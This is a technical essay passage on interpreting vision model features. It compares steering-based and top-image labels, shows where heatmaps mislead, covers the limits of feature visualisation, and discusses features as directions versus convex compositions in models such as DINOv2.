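*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* shows how much a label can depend on the way the evidence is presented. The paper examines the 300 features whose two labels, one from top images and one from steering a blank image, differed most in how well they matched the active regions. When the language model saw whole images with heatmaps, it gave an animal label to 125 features that steering had identified as background. When everything outside the active regions was hidden, it made this mistake for only 23. For example, it labeled a feature for tangled branches as a bird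 on a branch, because birds kept appearing in the top images. The 300 features were chosen for their disagreements, so the mistake is probably rarer overall.

Steering avoids this bias but doesn't give better labels by itself. To test the labels, the researchers generated new images from them and checked whether these activated the feature more than randomly chosen images did. With the encoder from Gemma 3, the generated images did so 67.5% of the time for labels from steering, 79.1% for labels from top images with heatmaps, and 83.8% when the language model used both. Steering with random directions gave much worse labels, so the feature does contribute to the labels that steering produces.

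Larger language models also wrote better labels for the same features, as one would expect if the features are real and a better observer describes them more accurately. But a comparison of two encoders could therefore be misleading if different language models labelled their features.

Even a good label may not show whether a feature captures surface style or an underlying construct. The same team found a SigLIP feature that seemed to represent depth, although earlier work had reported such features only in DINOv2. The steering label describes a blurred background that creates a sense of depth, so the feature might respond to distance or to blur. Testing it on images of a blurred object close to the camera and a sharp mountain far away would help show which.

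Fel and colleagues altered images to study the DINOv2 features that help predict depth. They found three groups of features. One responds to perspective lines, another to shadows and soft changes in lighting, and the third to changes in texture such as blur. Most features responded to a mixture of these cues, but some responded strongly to only one. The label "depth" suits the features that combine cues better than those that respond only to blur.

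### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Heatmaps show where in an image a feature is active, but they can lead to the wrong label when the cause is elsewhere in the image. Fel and colleagues found that two features tend to dominate for each ImageNet class in DINOv2. One is active on the object. The other is active everywhere except on the object, but only when the object is in the picture. If the object is a rabbit, an observer who saw the second feature's heatmaps would probably label it "grass", although an empty lawn would not activate it.

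Han and colleagues, who found the "Despair" feature that peaked on a bare floor, trace an activation back to the parts of the image that cause it. To check their method, they started with a blank image and added patches of the original one at a time. The feature's activation recovered much faster when they began with the patches their method ranked highest than with those where the feature was most active. The method helped a little even for features that were active in the right place.

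For most features, though, the heatmap isn't badly wrong, even in the layer where Han and colleagues found the most mismatches, so heatmaps remain a reasonable place to start. The exceptions matter because they are often abstract, such as features for "three" and for a knight in armour. Researchers who relied on heatmaps could mistake such features for responses to floors, walls and other backgrounds.

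### Pictures made from features

Feature visualisation can mislead, even though it starts from noise and so appears to avoid the problems of choosing a collection of existing pictures. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that a unit kept its usual response to photographs while its visualisation showed something unrelated. This works because visualisations look so unlike photographs that a network can process the two differently.

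Geirhos and colleagues also found that unaltered networks process visualisations very differently from natural images, so doubts about visualisation are not limited to networks built to deceive their users. Visualisation is easier to defend as one kind of evidence among several. For InceptionV1's curve detectors, researchers also had photographs, drawn curves and the weights, so their conclusion would stand without the visualisations.

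Gu and colleagues instead start their reconstructions from a real photograph. The images that most activated one feature showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the feature might have responded to the tail's position or to birds in flight. When the researchers increased the feature, the tail turned whiter, which supports a label about colour. A language model predicted activations better in seven of eight tests when it saw such reconstructions as well as images with high and low activation, but the gain was at most 1.8 percentage points.

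The decoded picture is only as reliable as the intervention. Single patch features moved in the intended direction 64.4% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Features of the token that summarises the whole image did so 87.0% of the time, but Gu and colleagues changed these features through many patch features at once. A label based on the picture should therefore come with a check that the feature moved as intended.

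### Features as directions

All these methods treat a feature as a direction in the model's activations that can be turned up or down. Fel and colleagues begin with the same assumption and describe DINOv2 with 32,000 directions. They require each direction to be a weighted average of activations from real images, which makes the sparse autoencoder more stable and rules out directions far from anything the model normally computes.

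The directions seem to reflect some of DINOv2's organisation. Probes for classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth relied on largely different groups of directions. The outlining probe, for example, relied on features active along the edges of animals and buildings. This is good evidence that the directions are useful for describing the model, but it doesn't show that they are the right unit.

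Fel and colleagues treat the assumption as a working hypothesis, then propose that representations are convex compositions, which are weighted averages whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For example, a model might represent dogs by their position between a poodle, a labrador and a husky. A labradoodle could have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Making it more like a poodle would raise the first weight and lower the second, and could continue only until the first weight reached 1.

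If that is right, "poodle" is a position among alternatives rather than a quantity that can grow without limit. Daujotas set a feature to 7.5 times its highest normal value, which could push an activation outside the region that has any meaning for the model. The generator would still produce a picture, and an observer could still name what changed. Researchers could test such a label by repeating the intervention at strengths that real images produce and checking whether the name still fits.
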